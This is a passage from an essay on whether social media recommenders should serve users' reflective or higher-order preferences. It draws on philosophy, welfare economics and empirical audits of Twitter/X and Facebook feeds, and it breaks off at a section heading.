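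Suppose Ruth's father edited a newspaper and her colleagues discuss foreign policy over lunch. She may want to want only serious news because she would be embarrassed if they knew what she watched. Her wish can be sincere and still come from fear of other people's contempt, though Caplan might suspect her of making it up.

Many gay people who grew up being told that their attractions were shameful have sincerely wished not to have them. If higher-order preferences always took priority, that wish would count for more than the attractions themselves, even though it came from the shame they were taught.

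A defender of the rule can reply that lower-order preferences have social origins too. Some of Ruth's taste for comedy may come from years of using the feed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that social influence can be part of what a preference is, as with a feminist's desire to uphold a norm of equality, but also that many social norms are oppressive. So a preference's social origin isn't enough to discredit it.

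It seems more useful to ask whether Ruth would keep the wish once she understood where it came from. She might realise that she admired her father's seriousness and wants to share it, or she might lose the wish. But her taste for comedy could pass or fail the same test, so the test doesn't automatically favour the higher-order preference.

### When the disowned desire is the better one

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly has described cases in which people do better by acting against their considered view. In *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000), a student called Emily believes that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she becomes restless and unhappy because of things that are good reasons for someone like her to leave. She quits on an impulse and thinks she is being irrational. Arpaly argues that leaving is more rational than staying would be, because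 Emily's feelings respond to reasons that her deliberation missed.

Arpaly also discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck finds he can't do it and blames himself for being weak. Few readers would want him to have acted on his considered judgement.

Ruth's comedy habit could resemble Emily's restlessness. Suppose that after an evening of only news, Ruth sleeps badly and snaps at her children, and a week later she remembers almost nothing she read. She has never connected these facts, but her appetite for comedy responds to them. Her wish to want only news, however, is based on an idea of herself that she formed at twenty.

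One reply is that Ruth would give up the wish if somebody pointed all this out, so more reflection would favour comedy. That is a good defence of reflection, but it gives up the claim that higher-order preferences take priority, because reflection would favour the lower-order preference. Arpaly's cases also don't show that disowned desires are usually wise. The unwilling addict's craving isn't a response to a good reason for taking the drug that he has overlooked. To tell Emily from the addict, we need to know what each person's desire responds to, and we can't learn that from the order of their preferences.

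### The dispute over laundered preferences

Welfare economists also disagree about which preferences should count in measuring how well off someone is. Few people think that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Theorists who base welfare on preferences therefore usually filter some out ("laundering") or refine them by asking what the person would want under better conditions. The economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1977 that welfare depends on a person's true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for choosing.

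The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a more cautious version. He denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, but he thinks preferences are good evidence of well-being when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. On this view, analysts should try to remove the influence of flaws such as inattention, short-sightedness, addiction and conformity.

Laundering could remove Ruth's wish about news rather than her taste for comedy. Conformity is on Hausman's list, so the wish may be the preference that needs correcting. A fully informed Ruth would also know how much better she sleeps after the comedy.

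*Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, by the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, questions whether people have underlying preferences for laundering to uncover. In one experiment they discuss, the median value of a coffee mug was $7.12 among students who had just received one and were asked about selling it back, but $3.12 among students choosing between a mug and money. The wording of the offer seems a poor reason to value a mug at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show which figure is wrong.

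Their main argument concerns an ordinary man called Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who is just like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. If laundering works, SuperReasoner's choice should reveal what Joe really prefers. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this information may not determine which matters more to him. He still feels drawn to whichever is more prominent, and it is hard to see what error he would make by taking it. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference to recover.

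A feed is like the cafeteria counter, since users tend to watch what comes first. If Ruth watches news when news is at the top and comedy when comedy is at the top, there may be no fact about which she would choose if position had no influence. The paper also casts doubt on treating System 2, or slow thinking, as the real person, as Kleinberg and colleagues do in their model. Slow thinking evolved later than fast thinking and mostly helps when fast thinking runs into difficulty, so it needn't have a complete set of preferences of its own.

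Hausman replied with the example of a woman who cares about her health, goes on sugar binges and regrets each one. He argued that her regret and her concern for her health are ordinary facts about her, and that they support the judgement that she would prefer fruit if she were rational. In his view, this judgement doesn't require supposing that a perfectly rational agent lives inside her. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised, but maintained that his example makes sense only if there is such an agent.

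Hausman seems to have the stronger argument in this case, because everything else we know about the woman supports it. Some defenders of laundering have since turned the idea into a general test, which counts whichever preference fits best with the person's other attitudes. But in Ruth's case, the test could favour either preference or neither. Her wish to want news fits her regret at bedtime and her admiration for her father, while her taste for comedy fits her belief that people need rest and her wish to be patient with her children.

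Some laundering is uncontroversial. Infante and his co-authors accept that a household makes a mistake if it picks the more expensive of two tariffs for exactly the same energy. Similarly, if Ruth clicks on a video whose title misdescribes it, a platform can safely discount the click. Infante and his co-authors also accept that a doctor treating an unconscious patient might have to reconcile the patient's inconsistent earlier answers to reach a decision. They call this regularisation, and they object only if the doctor claims to have discovered what the patient really wanted. A platform that reduces Ruth's preferences to one ranking is in the same position as the doctor, though it can usually ask her.

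### Preferences built by the question

Asking people what they prefer assumes that they already have a preference to report. One bet might offer a 9 in 10 chance of winning £4 and another a 1 in 10 chance of winning £36, so that each pays £3.60 on average. From 1971 onwards, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that, given bets of this kind, many people choose the one they are more likely to win but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. People seem to pay more attention to the amounts of money when they name a price, and to the odds when they choose. Slovic concluded that people often form a preference as they answer, based partly on whatever the question makes prominent.

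Higher-order preferences seem at least as vulnerable to this. If Watson is right that people seldom think about which desires they want, many will have no view until someone asks. "Do you want to be better informed?" might lead Ruth to wish she wanted only news, whereas "What helps you unwind?" might not. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that can be filled in only one way, which reflection might discover, from gaps that could be filled in several. If Ruth's gap could be filled in several ways, a platform that asks her about it helps decide her answer.

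A preference can be constructed without being arbitrary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people normally construct their preferences from their values when they make choices, and they propose modelling this in stages. A person evaluates the options by each relevant value, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides. Ruth might rate news highly for keeping her informed and comedy highly for cheering her up. She might give more weight to being informed at breakfast and to being cheered up after a bad day. On some evenings she may be unable to weigh the two, and the model can leave that comparison unresolved. The model can represent all of this without assuming that either kind of programme is what she really wants.

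### The theory recommenders lack

Recommender researchers have mostly avoided these disputes. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, note that the field's traditional task of finding good items for a user is close to the idea of revealed preference. They object that treating recommendation as predicting preferences neglects where those preferences come from, how easily they change and how much they depend on context.

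The usual justification for recommenders is that they estimate people's preferences and make people better off by satisfying them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Most of its research, they say, has no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare and instead refers vaguely to economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They outline a research programme to fill the gap.

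They criticize people who build and study recommenders, but critics of predictive feeds need such a theory too. Saying that a feed should serve second-order desires is also a claim about which preferences matter, and Ruth's case shows that that claim isn't obviously true.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) is one attempt to be more explicit. It defines welfare as net utility for suggestions about what to do and where to go, which require a journey even if the place is a disappointment. If it is doubtful that a suggestion would leave the user better off, the system should either make no recommendation or prefer safer options. That is sensible advice for choosing a restaurant, but it doesn't settle Ruth's case, because she disagrees with herself about what should count as a benefit.

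Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want alignment, the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, to stop treating preferences as its target. They propose that each system should instead follow standards suited to its role. A news app that filled up with comedy would then be failing at its job, however much comedy Ruth watched. A general-purpose assistant should respect the values behind a person's preferences, and those values can take priority over an immediate request. When a choice is hard, the assistant should help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. This is close to Watson's position, since it gives authority to values and attaches no importance to the order of a preference.

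The proposal works best where people agree on what a system is for. A social media feed provides news, notices and comedy, and these roles have different standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate the standards, but reaching agreement is the hard part. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that even the standards for a single role can be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be weighed on a common scale. An editor's work, for instance, has to be both thorough and readable. The objection shows that roles don't remove hard choices, though this matters less for an assistant that leaves such choices to the user.

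Designers who want to give higher-order preferences priority also have few tools so far. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises preference models partly because they can equate addiction with authentic preference. It favours "thick models of value", which are meant to capture the structure of people's values and their reasons for them, but it describes these models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

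### How much weight Ruth's wish deserves

Ruth's wish still deserves some weight as evidence. It gives a platform reason to doubt that she is content with her viewing, which it could otherwise reasonably infer from her hundreds of hours of comedy. That reason is stronger if she has had the wish for years, if she can connect it to something she values, and if she still has it after learning where it came from and what the comedy does for her. The same conditions add weight to any reflective preference, whatever its order.

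Ruth's wish matters most in deciding how the feed should affect her tastes. If the platform strengthens her appetite for comedy, it can't justify this by pointing out how much comedy she now watches, because the strength of that appetite is what she objects to. There should therefore be a presumption against cultivating a desire that a user, on reflection, doesn't want to have. The platform can still show Ruth clips she enjoys, as long as it isn't trying to make her want more of them.

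Acting on even this limited claim can do harm. A woman who is ashamed of her attraction to other women might sincerely wish she didn't feel it. A feed that followed the presumption might then stop recommending series with lesbian characters to her, even if watching them would have helped her accept herself. A platform will rarely know whether such a wish comes from a person's values or from her shame, so if it acts on the wish at all, it should make it easy for her to change her mind.

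## How far behaviour and stated preferences diverge

The practical case for changing feeds depends on how many real users resemble Ruth, who is invented. If people nearly always want to see the posts they react to, asking them what they want would change their feeds little. To measure the gap, researchers need to know both how people behave towards a set of posts and what they say about them. Platforms hold most of the behavioural data, so outside researchers usually compare the posts that an engagement-based algorithm selects with the posts that people say they want.

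### Twitter's choices, rated tweet by tweet

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made this comparison with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and hid them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the roughly twenty tweets from both timelines, mixed together in random order. One question asked whether they wanted to "be shown tweets like" this one when they used Twitter, with yes, no and indifferent as the possible answers.

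The chronological timeline is a useful baseline because it controls for whom people choose to follow. Someone who follows angry columnists will see angry tweets in either timeline, so any extra anger in the algorithmic timeline comes from the algorithm's selection.

The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the chronological tweets varied.

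| Measure | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side ("out-group animosity") | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to be shown such tweets | +0.06 |
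| Wanting to be shown such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.06 would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm would outscore a random chronological one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, it would do so about 45 times in 100.

So people did not generally reject the tweets the algorithm chose, but they liked them barely more than a plain list of recent tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline. If time spent were a good guide to what people want to see, they should have clearly preferred the algorithm's tweets.

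The algorithm's selection did as well overall as tweets from accounts users had chosen to follow, which is impressive because it also included tweets from accounts they didn't follow. But this doesn't excuse the political tweets it picked, which users wanted less than the ones they would have seen without it.

The audit also didn't record what participants did with each tweet. It used the algorithm's selection as a stand-in for their behaviour, but that selection also depends on how Twitter weights different actions. According to Twitter's 2023 documentation, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. A tweet could reach the top because a few people were likely to argue with it, even if most would have scrolled past. Part of the gap may therefore come from Twitter's weights rather than from a difference between what users do and what they say.

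Participants also had to rate every tweet, including those they would normally have ignored. They were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more often Democrats (56 percent compared with 43 percent), so the exact figures may not hold for Twitter as a whole.

### X's ranking since 2023

Twitter became X in July 2023, and the company has changed its algorithm since the earlier audit. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the code that X released in 2025. The code still scored each post by a weighted sum of predicted engagement, and its default model predicted 15 kinds of engagement. It listed 30 weights, all set to zero by default. X left out the values it actually used, so outsiders could not tell which predicted reactions raised a post's score.

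X cut the weight on a reply from 13.5 to 5.0 in the ranking weights it published in August 2026, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was developing models to predict more accurately how long users view posts and whether they finish reading them. These are also engagement signals, though finishing a long post may take more thought than writing a quick, angry reply.

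The 2023 figures therefore describe an algorithm that X no longer runs. Some of the pattern seems to have survived, at least until the reply weight fell. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (June 2026) reports that X's algorithmic feed amplified toxic content by 80 percent for left-leaning users, compared with the chronological feed, but had no significant effect for right-leaning users. AI agents can record what a feed contains but have no preferences to report, so the audit doesn't show whether people still want the political posts less.

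### Replying to what one rejects

The weight on replies matters because people often reply to posts they dislike. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied this with 715 American X users in September and October 2024 (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and following rules. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, and the researchers checked which of them the algorithm promoted.

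A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's ranking of the values matched the other ranking perfectly, and −1 would mean that it was exactly reversed. Participants' values had a weak positive correlation with the values expressed by the accounts they followed (0.30) and a weak negative correlation with the values that the algorithm amplified (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Participants also underestimated the mismatch.

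How closely people's behaviour matched their values depended heavily on which behaviour was measured. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the party and the action. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. A platform that learned from likes would therefore infer different preferences for the same people than one that learned from replies.

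Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded. But if each reply counted as 27 likes and every other action as one like, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total weight. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which a Democrat replies to a conservative post to rebut it, the algorithm treats the reply as a sign of strong interest, and the Democrat is shown more such posts. They say that experiments still need to test this explanation. Their analysis of individual engagement rests on only 961 actions by 149 people.

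A feed can also conflict with a user's values and still show them what they want to read. A user who cares little for tradition may want to know what traditionalists are saying, and may be glad to have argued with them. The values questionnaire can't distinguish this user from someone who regrets every argument. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes experiments in which feeds ranked by users' own values also differed substantially from X's, and the same caution applies to that result. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein warns that re-ranking feeds by stated values could make them do little more than echo personal tastes.

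### A timeline built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues had already found signs of that problem when they simulated a feed ranked by stated preferences. They scored each participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then built the new timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. A participant who answered yes to seven tweets and was indifferent to six would get all seven plus a random three of the six.

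This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's timeline.

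Suppose a Democrat's pool includes two tweets insulting Republicans and two insulting Democrats, and she says she wants to see only the first two. Her new timeline has half as many insults, but all of them are aimed at Republicans. This may explain why readers didn't feel significantly better about either side after reading the simulated timeline than after reading the algorithm's.

Milli and colleagues note that their pool held only twenty tweets, about half of them selected by engagement. A user might welcome a polite tweet from an opponent, but the pool may not have included one. A platform could search a far larger pool, but it would have to predict most of the answers, whereas the simulation used real ones. The improvement in mood is also less impressive than it looks, because the same person reported, in one sitting, how a tweet made them feel and whether they wanted more like it. Selecting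 the tweets people wanted was therefore almost certain to select ones that made them feel good.

In another version, the researchers broke ties by preferring tweets without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. The result suggests that ranking by stated preferences needn't create an echo chamber, but the improvement came from the researchers' tie-breaking rule, which users hadn't asked for.

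### The opposite result on Facebook

Agan, Davenport and colleagues concluded in *Automating Automaticity* (2023, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute) that engagement ranking on Facebook seems to have favoured people's own groups, and that ranking by stated preferences would have reduced that bias.

The researchers began with a laboratory experiment in which participants chose between films recommended by strangers, whose names indicated whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Participants favoured their own group, and the bias was stronger among those randomly assigned to choose in a hurry. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried choices, and more biased than the participants themselves.

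The researchers then audited two Facebook algorithms. The News Feed, which ranked friends' posts, tended to place posts higher when users said they wanted to view them. But when a white user was equally keen to see two posts, the feed tended to rank a Black friend's post lower. In India, it similarly disadvantaged Hindu friends of Muslim users and Muslim friends of Hindu users. The researchers detected no such bias in "People You May Know", which suggests new friends, and users reported behaving less automatically when looking through possible friends than when scrolling through posts.

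That pattern fits the theory that algorithms absorb more bias from faster behaviour, but choosing friends differs from reading posts in many ways besides speed. The laboratory experiment is better evidence for the theory because participants were randomly assigned to hurry or not, although it tested film recommendations rather than a social media feed.

Milli and colleagues suggest that their result differs because they defined groups by politics instead of race or religion. People may favour their own political side partly because they have thought about it, in which case thinking more slowly wouldn't remove that preference. This seems likely, since people can give reasons for avoiding political opponents' posts.

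People may also answer one question more candidly than the other. Many users will say they don't want to see tweets from the other party, but few white users would tell a researcher they want fewer posts from their Black friends. If some people conceal such a preference, the comparison with stated preferences will overstate how much of the feed's bias comes from automatic behaviour.

A simpler explanation is that the two algorithms chose from different pools. Facebook's News Feed ranked posts from friends, whereas Twitter's algorithm could also add tweets from strangers, including political opponents whose tweets provoke a reaction. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, looked only at accounts that people already followed. For 51 far-left participants, Twitter's algorithm amplified tweets from far-left accounts by about 22 percent,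 with an uncertainty range of 5 to 43 percent. So engagement ranking may favour a user's own side among the accounts they follow while adding hostile strangers from the other side. This may have changed by late 2024, when Epstein and colleagues found a mismatch with Democrats' values even among followed accounts.

The effect of either kind of ranking on exposure to other groups depends on which groups are involved and whose posts are available, so evidence from Facebook friends doesn't show what would happen in a feed of political strangers.

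### Ten coins and twenty young adults

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared people's hurried reactions to posts with their considered preferences. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 a mock feed of eight Facebook posts from reliable and unreliable sources, and one minute to scroll through it and react instinctively. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but hadn't engaged with reliable sources significantly more in the first feed.

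Allocating coins forces people to make trade-offs, which a yes-or-no question doesn't. However, the threshold for counting someone as having a gap was low, since they only had to engage with low-quality news after giving that type of content one coin or none. Ten coins split equally among eight posts is 1.25 each, so someone who gave an unreliable source one coin had asked for nearly an equal share of it, and engaging with it hardly contradicts that choice.

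Kim and colleagues wanted to learn how people understand the gap, so they interviewed only people who showed one. We therefore can't tell from their final sample of 20 how common gaps are, and we can't tell from the earlier survey either. The researchers excluded only four people for having no gap, but the threshold was so low that almost anyone would have met it.

The interviews better show how people experience the gap between behaviour and stated preferences. One participant had liked a single conspiracy theory post and was then shown many more. Participants also arranged a feed for one of three fictional users, such as a cautious 18-year-old with no settled politics. Their feeds were less similar to a ranking by total engagement than random orderings were, and put more trustworthy sources at the top.

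The feeds that participants designed also included about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, unlike Milli and colleagues' simulated timeline. This is probably partly because the researchers had deliberately balanced the 15 available posts and participants were designing a feed for somebody else. A person may think an 18-year-old should hear both sides and still skip the other side's posts in their own feed. Kim and colleagues used fictional users to reduce the temptation for participants to give flattering answers about themselves, but as a result the feeds reflected what participants thought suitable for others.

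### Evidence from commitment

Participants in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's screen-time experiment showed what they wanted by restricting their own use, which avoids the problem of people giving answers that make them look good. The experiment found that 78 percent set binding limits, and use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day.

This evidence is hard for a defender of revealed preferences to dismiss because it shows a gap between two kinds of behaviour. Someone who sets a scrolling limit in the morning and reaches it at night has made two conflicting choices, and an algorithm trained only on the evening's scrolling learns only from the second.

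But the experiment measured only time spent, not opinions of the content. A user who wants to stop at 11 p.m. may be happy with everything her feed showed her before then, and better posts might keep her up even later. People who join a study of screen time may also be unusually keen to reduce theirs, and giving them a tool for setting limits may encourage them to use it. So the 78 percent shouldn't be taken as the share of all users who want help, and especially not as the share who dislike their recommendations.

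### What happened when researchers changed the feed

Field experiments can show how people respond to a different feed over months, which surveys and simulations can't. The largest recent one, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five new rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension either left each feed unchanged or applied one of the rankings. One ranking promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible sources.

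Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. These effects are small, but earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that restored chronological feeds, had found none. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones.

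None of the five rankings used participants' stated preferences, but the experiment shows how behaviour and people's own reports can diverge. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 on X, so X's own ranking wasn't maximising even the time people spent there. Participants' reports of their experiences on social media became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. This figure combines all three platforms, so it doesn't prove that the people who spent longer on X enjoyed it less. But a platform that looked only at time on X would have judged the change a success and missed the decline in reported experiences.

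Reported experience worsened most under two rankings, one that added news and one that replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may upset people and that the changes may have displaced posts they valued. Adding news also significantly reduced hostility, as only one other ranking did. So a feed can be better for politics but less pleasant for its users, and an algorithm based on stated preferences would probably not have chosen the feed with added news.

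To find out what a stated-preference feed does, researchers would need to randomly assign people to feeds ranked by their own answers and follow them for months. Smaller tests give some indication. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred feeds generated from an interview 48 percent of the time and the baseline 29 percent. In a much larger test at Meta, a survey term raised both ratings and engagement, which suggests that the gap between stated preferences and behaviour is sometimes narrow enough for a platform to improve both measures.

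### "Do you want to see this?"

Brown's argument requires a different measurement, because it concerns whether people endorse their desires. The main studies asked about, or observed, other things:

| Study | Evidence collected | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Whether users want to be shown such tweets | Tweets |
| Agan and colleagues | Whether users want to view a post | Posts |
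| Kim and colleagues | Coins given to types of news | The content of an ideal feed |
| Epstein and colleagues | A questionnaire about basic values | What matters in life |
| Allcott, Gentzkow and Song | Limits that people set for themselves | Time spent, and perhaps the wish to spend it |
| Stray and colleagues | Reports of recent experiences | How social media use has gone |

The questions about tweets, posts and news are about lower-order preferences, even when people answer them carefully. Only the screen-time limits come close to a higher-order preference, and they may just reflect a wish for sleep.

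The gap measured in these studies is therefore little guide to the size of the one that worries Brown. Suppose a viewer watches 100 clips of quarrels. She says she wants to see more clips like 70 of them, but not like the other 30. A survey like Milli and colleagues' would find a gap of 30 clips. But she may wish that 40 of the 70 didn't appeal to her, and the survey would count those as successes. The 30 she rejected may involve no inner conflict if they merely played while she was cooking.

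Some people probably express a higher-order preference when asked whether they want to be shown a kind of content. A man who can't resist watching clips of quarrels, but wishes he could, may say no because he knows he will watch them if they appear. His answer looks the same in the data as that of someone who finds quarrels dull. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to ask each person whether they enjoy such clips and, separately, whether they wish they enjoyed them less.

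Nobody in these studies answered that second question, so they don't test Brown's claim that engagement signals correlate poorly with second-order desires.

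## Can systems elicit reflective preferences in practice?

A platform could already ask people whether they wish they enjoyed quarrels less, but it would need enough people to answer and a way to rank posts using their answers. Researchers and companies have tried methods ranging from a single tap to a long interview. The methods that reveal the most about people usually require the most effort from them, and few people put in much effort.

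### One question about one video

An item survey asks users about something they have just seen. YouTube and Meta predict how users would answer and add these predictions to their ranking formulas. Meta also uses the predictions before ranking, to build a profile of each user's interests that helps select candidate videos. This matters because a ranking formula can only promote videos that have been selected as candidates.

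Meta needs to predict survey answers because it collects only thousands a day. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives a figure of 200 billion daily views for YouTube Shorts. On a service of that size, 10,000 answers a day would be one for every 20 million views. Several platforms told the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' 2024 paper that the same model predicted answers better for some subjects and users than for others. A model that works for cat videos may do badly on politics, so a platform may need to run extra surveys on political content.

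The wording of the question also affects what the platform learns. Workshop participants had often seen large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by making "good" the second-worst of five options: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

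Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can take advantage of this sensitivity by trying out wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the resulting term in the value model would record users' answers to a question the company picked because of those answers.

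In 2024 the evidence that surveys help platforms keep their users was mostly private. Several companies at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, while others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Meta has since reported that its survey model improved retention on Facebook Reels, but did not say by how much. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes a survey about people's future intentions instead of their immediate satisfaction. The answers were better than engagement signals or other surveys at predicting whether users would return the next day, especially for users with little history. The paper also reports gains in engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day experiment.

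Two weeks may be too short to see the full effect. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms from the feeds of a random group of users, who were more active after a month and less active after two years. Both changes used quality scores, not surveys, but if surveys work similarly, a company that runs short tests could drop a survey term before its benefits appear.

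Retention is also an odd test of whether a platform has understood its users. Suppose a survey asks whether people would rather spend less time on the app, and those who say yes keep coming back anyway. Their answers may be sincere, but they would not predict retention. A company that kept only the questions that predict retention would drop this one, and would be collecting stated preferences just to predict behaviour.

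Most platforms at the workshop used surveys, but a commentary by the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls their use as recommendation signals "far from pervasive".

### Buttons and sliders

A "not interested" button lets users give an opinion without waiting for a survey. Pressing it typically hides the item, and the platform can use the presses to train a model that predicts which other posts people would dismiss. This can improve feeds even for people who never use the button. According to a 2022 Facebook analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people used negative reactions only about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. Yet when Facebook added predicted dislikes to its ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 percent and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

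The button may do less for the person who presses it. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes such controls as often ineffective, citing research by Mozilla, and Barua and colleagues point out that users struggle to see whether a press had any effect. A press is also ambiguous, because someone who dismisses a cookery clip may be tired of cookery, dislike the presenter or have seen the clip already. Some people use controls to affect what others see, for instance by reporting posts they disagree with, so some platforms limit how much these signals count.

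Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find or prompting people to use them. Between 1 and 10 percent of Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed.

People who don't change a setting aren't necessarily content with it. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on. When the app hid the counts by default, 35 percent left them hidden, almost 50 times the proportion. Neither figure measures what people want, since many of those who left the counts visible in the first case had probably never found the setting, and some of the 35 percent may never have noticed that the counts were missing.

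Sliders and toggles for values let users express preferences about more than a single post. In systems that Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe, users choose values such as "cheerful", "knowledge" or "tradition", and a language model re-ranks posts by how well they express them. In a simple hypothetical version, a bicycle tutorial scores 0.9 for knowledge and 0.3 for cheerfulness, and a joke scores 0.1 and 0.9. If a user gives knowledge a weight of 2 and cheerfulness a weight of 1, the tutorial ranks first, by 2.1 to 1.1. If she swaps the weights, the joke ranks first, by 1.9 to 1.5.

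A slider lets a user make this decision once instead of post by post, and it shows the kind of trade-off that a platform's own weights usually hide. But these systems only reorder posts that the platform has already selected, so a user who wants more knowledge gets only the most informative of those posts. Kim and colleagues add that a fixed list of categories makes users easy to compare but may leave out what matters to them. Someone who values knowledge highly may also not want a lecture at ten at night.

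### Instructions in ordinary language

Language models let people write what they want in their own words. In CTRL-Rec, the request becomes an extra term in the usual formula:

Score(u, i, r) = engagement score(u, i) + w × v(u, i, r)

Here v estimates how satisfied user u would be with item i, given request r, and w is the request's weight. A request can be a passing wish, such as films with bad weather, or a standing rule, such as no political content after 8 p.m.

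Calculating v by having a language model judge every item would take billions of judgements per request on a large platform. Carroll, Foote and colleagues instead trained a faster system on 220,000 judgements that a language model made of films against simulated requests. The system turns each request and each film into a list of numbers, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to approximate the language model's judgement. It can prepare the films' lists in advance, so a new request takes only one language-model computation and can influence which films become candidates at all.

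A recommender system that asks people what they want does not have to infer their general wishes from clicks, but to rank items it still has to predict how those wishes apply to each one. If someone asks for posts that are "funny and witty but not mean", a model has to predict which jokes that person would find mean.

Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films, tried the system for eight minutes and spent another eight with only filters for genre and decade. On a seven-point scale, they rated the ease of expressing their preferences at 6.2 with the language control and 3.2 without it. Their satisfaction with the recommendations averaged 5.7 with the control and 4.9 without it. The share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15 percent without the control to 5 percent with it.

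The researchers also report no loss of engagement, because participants marked 16 percent of the films as "Interested" with the language control and 14 percent without it. But this measure is closer to a stated preference than to the behaviour platforms worry about. Participants didn't have to watch the films, and people often say they are interested in films they never watch. Letterboxd users are also mostly film enthusiasts, who are probably better at describing their tastes than casual users of a video app. Participants at the 2024 workshop doubted that people who rarely press a button would write full sentences to an assistant.

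### What the apps offer now

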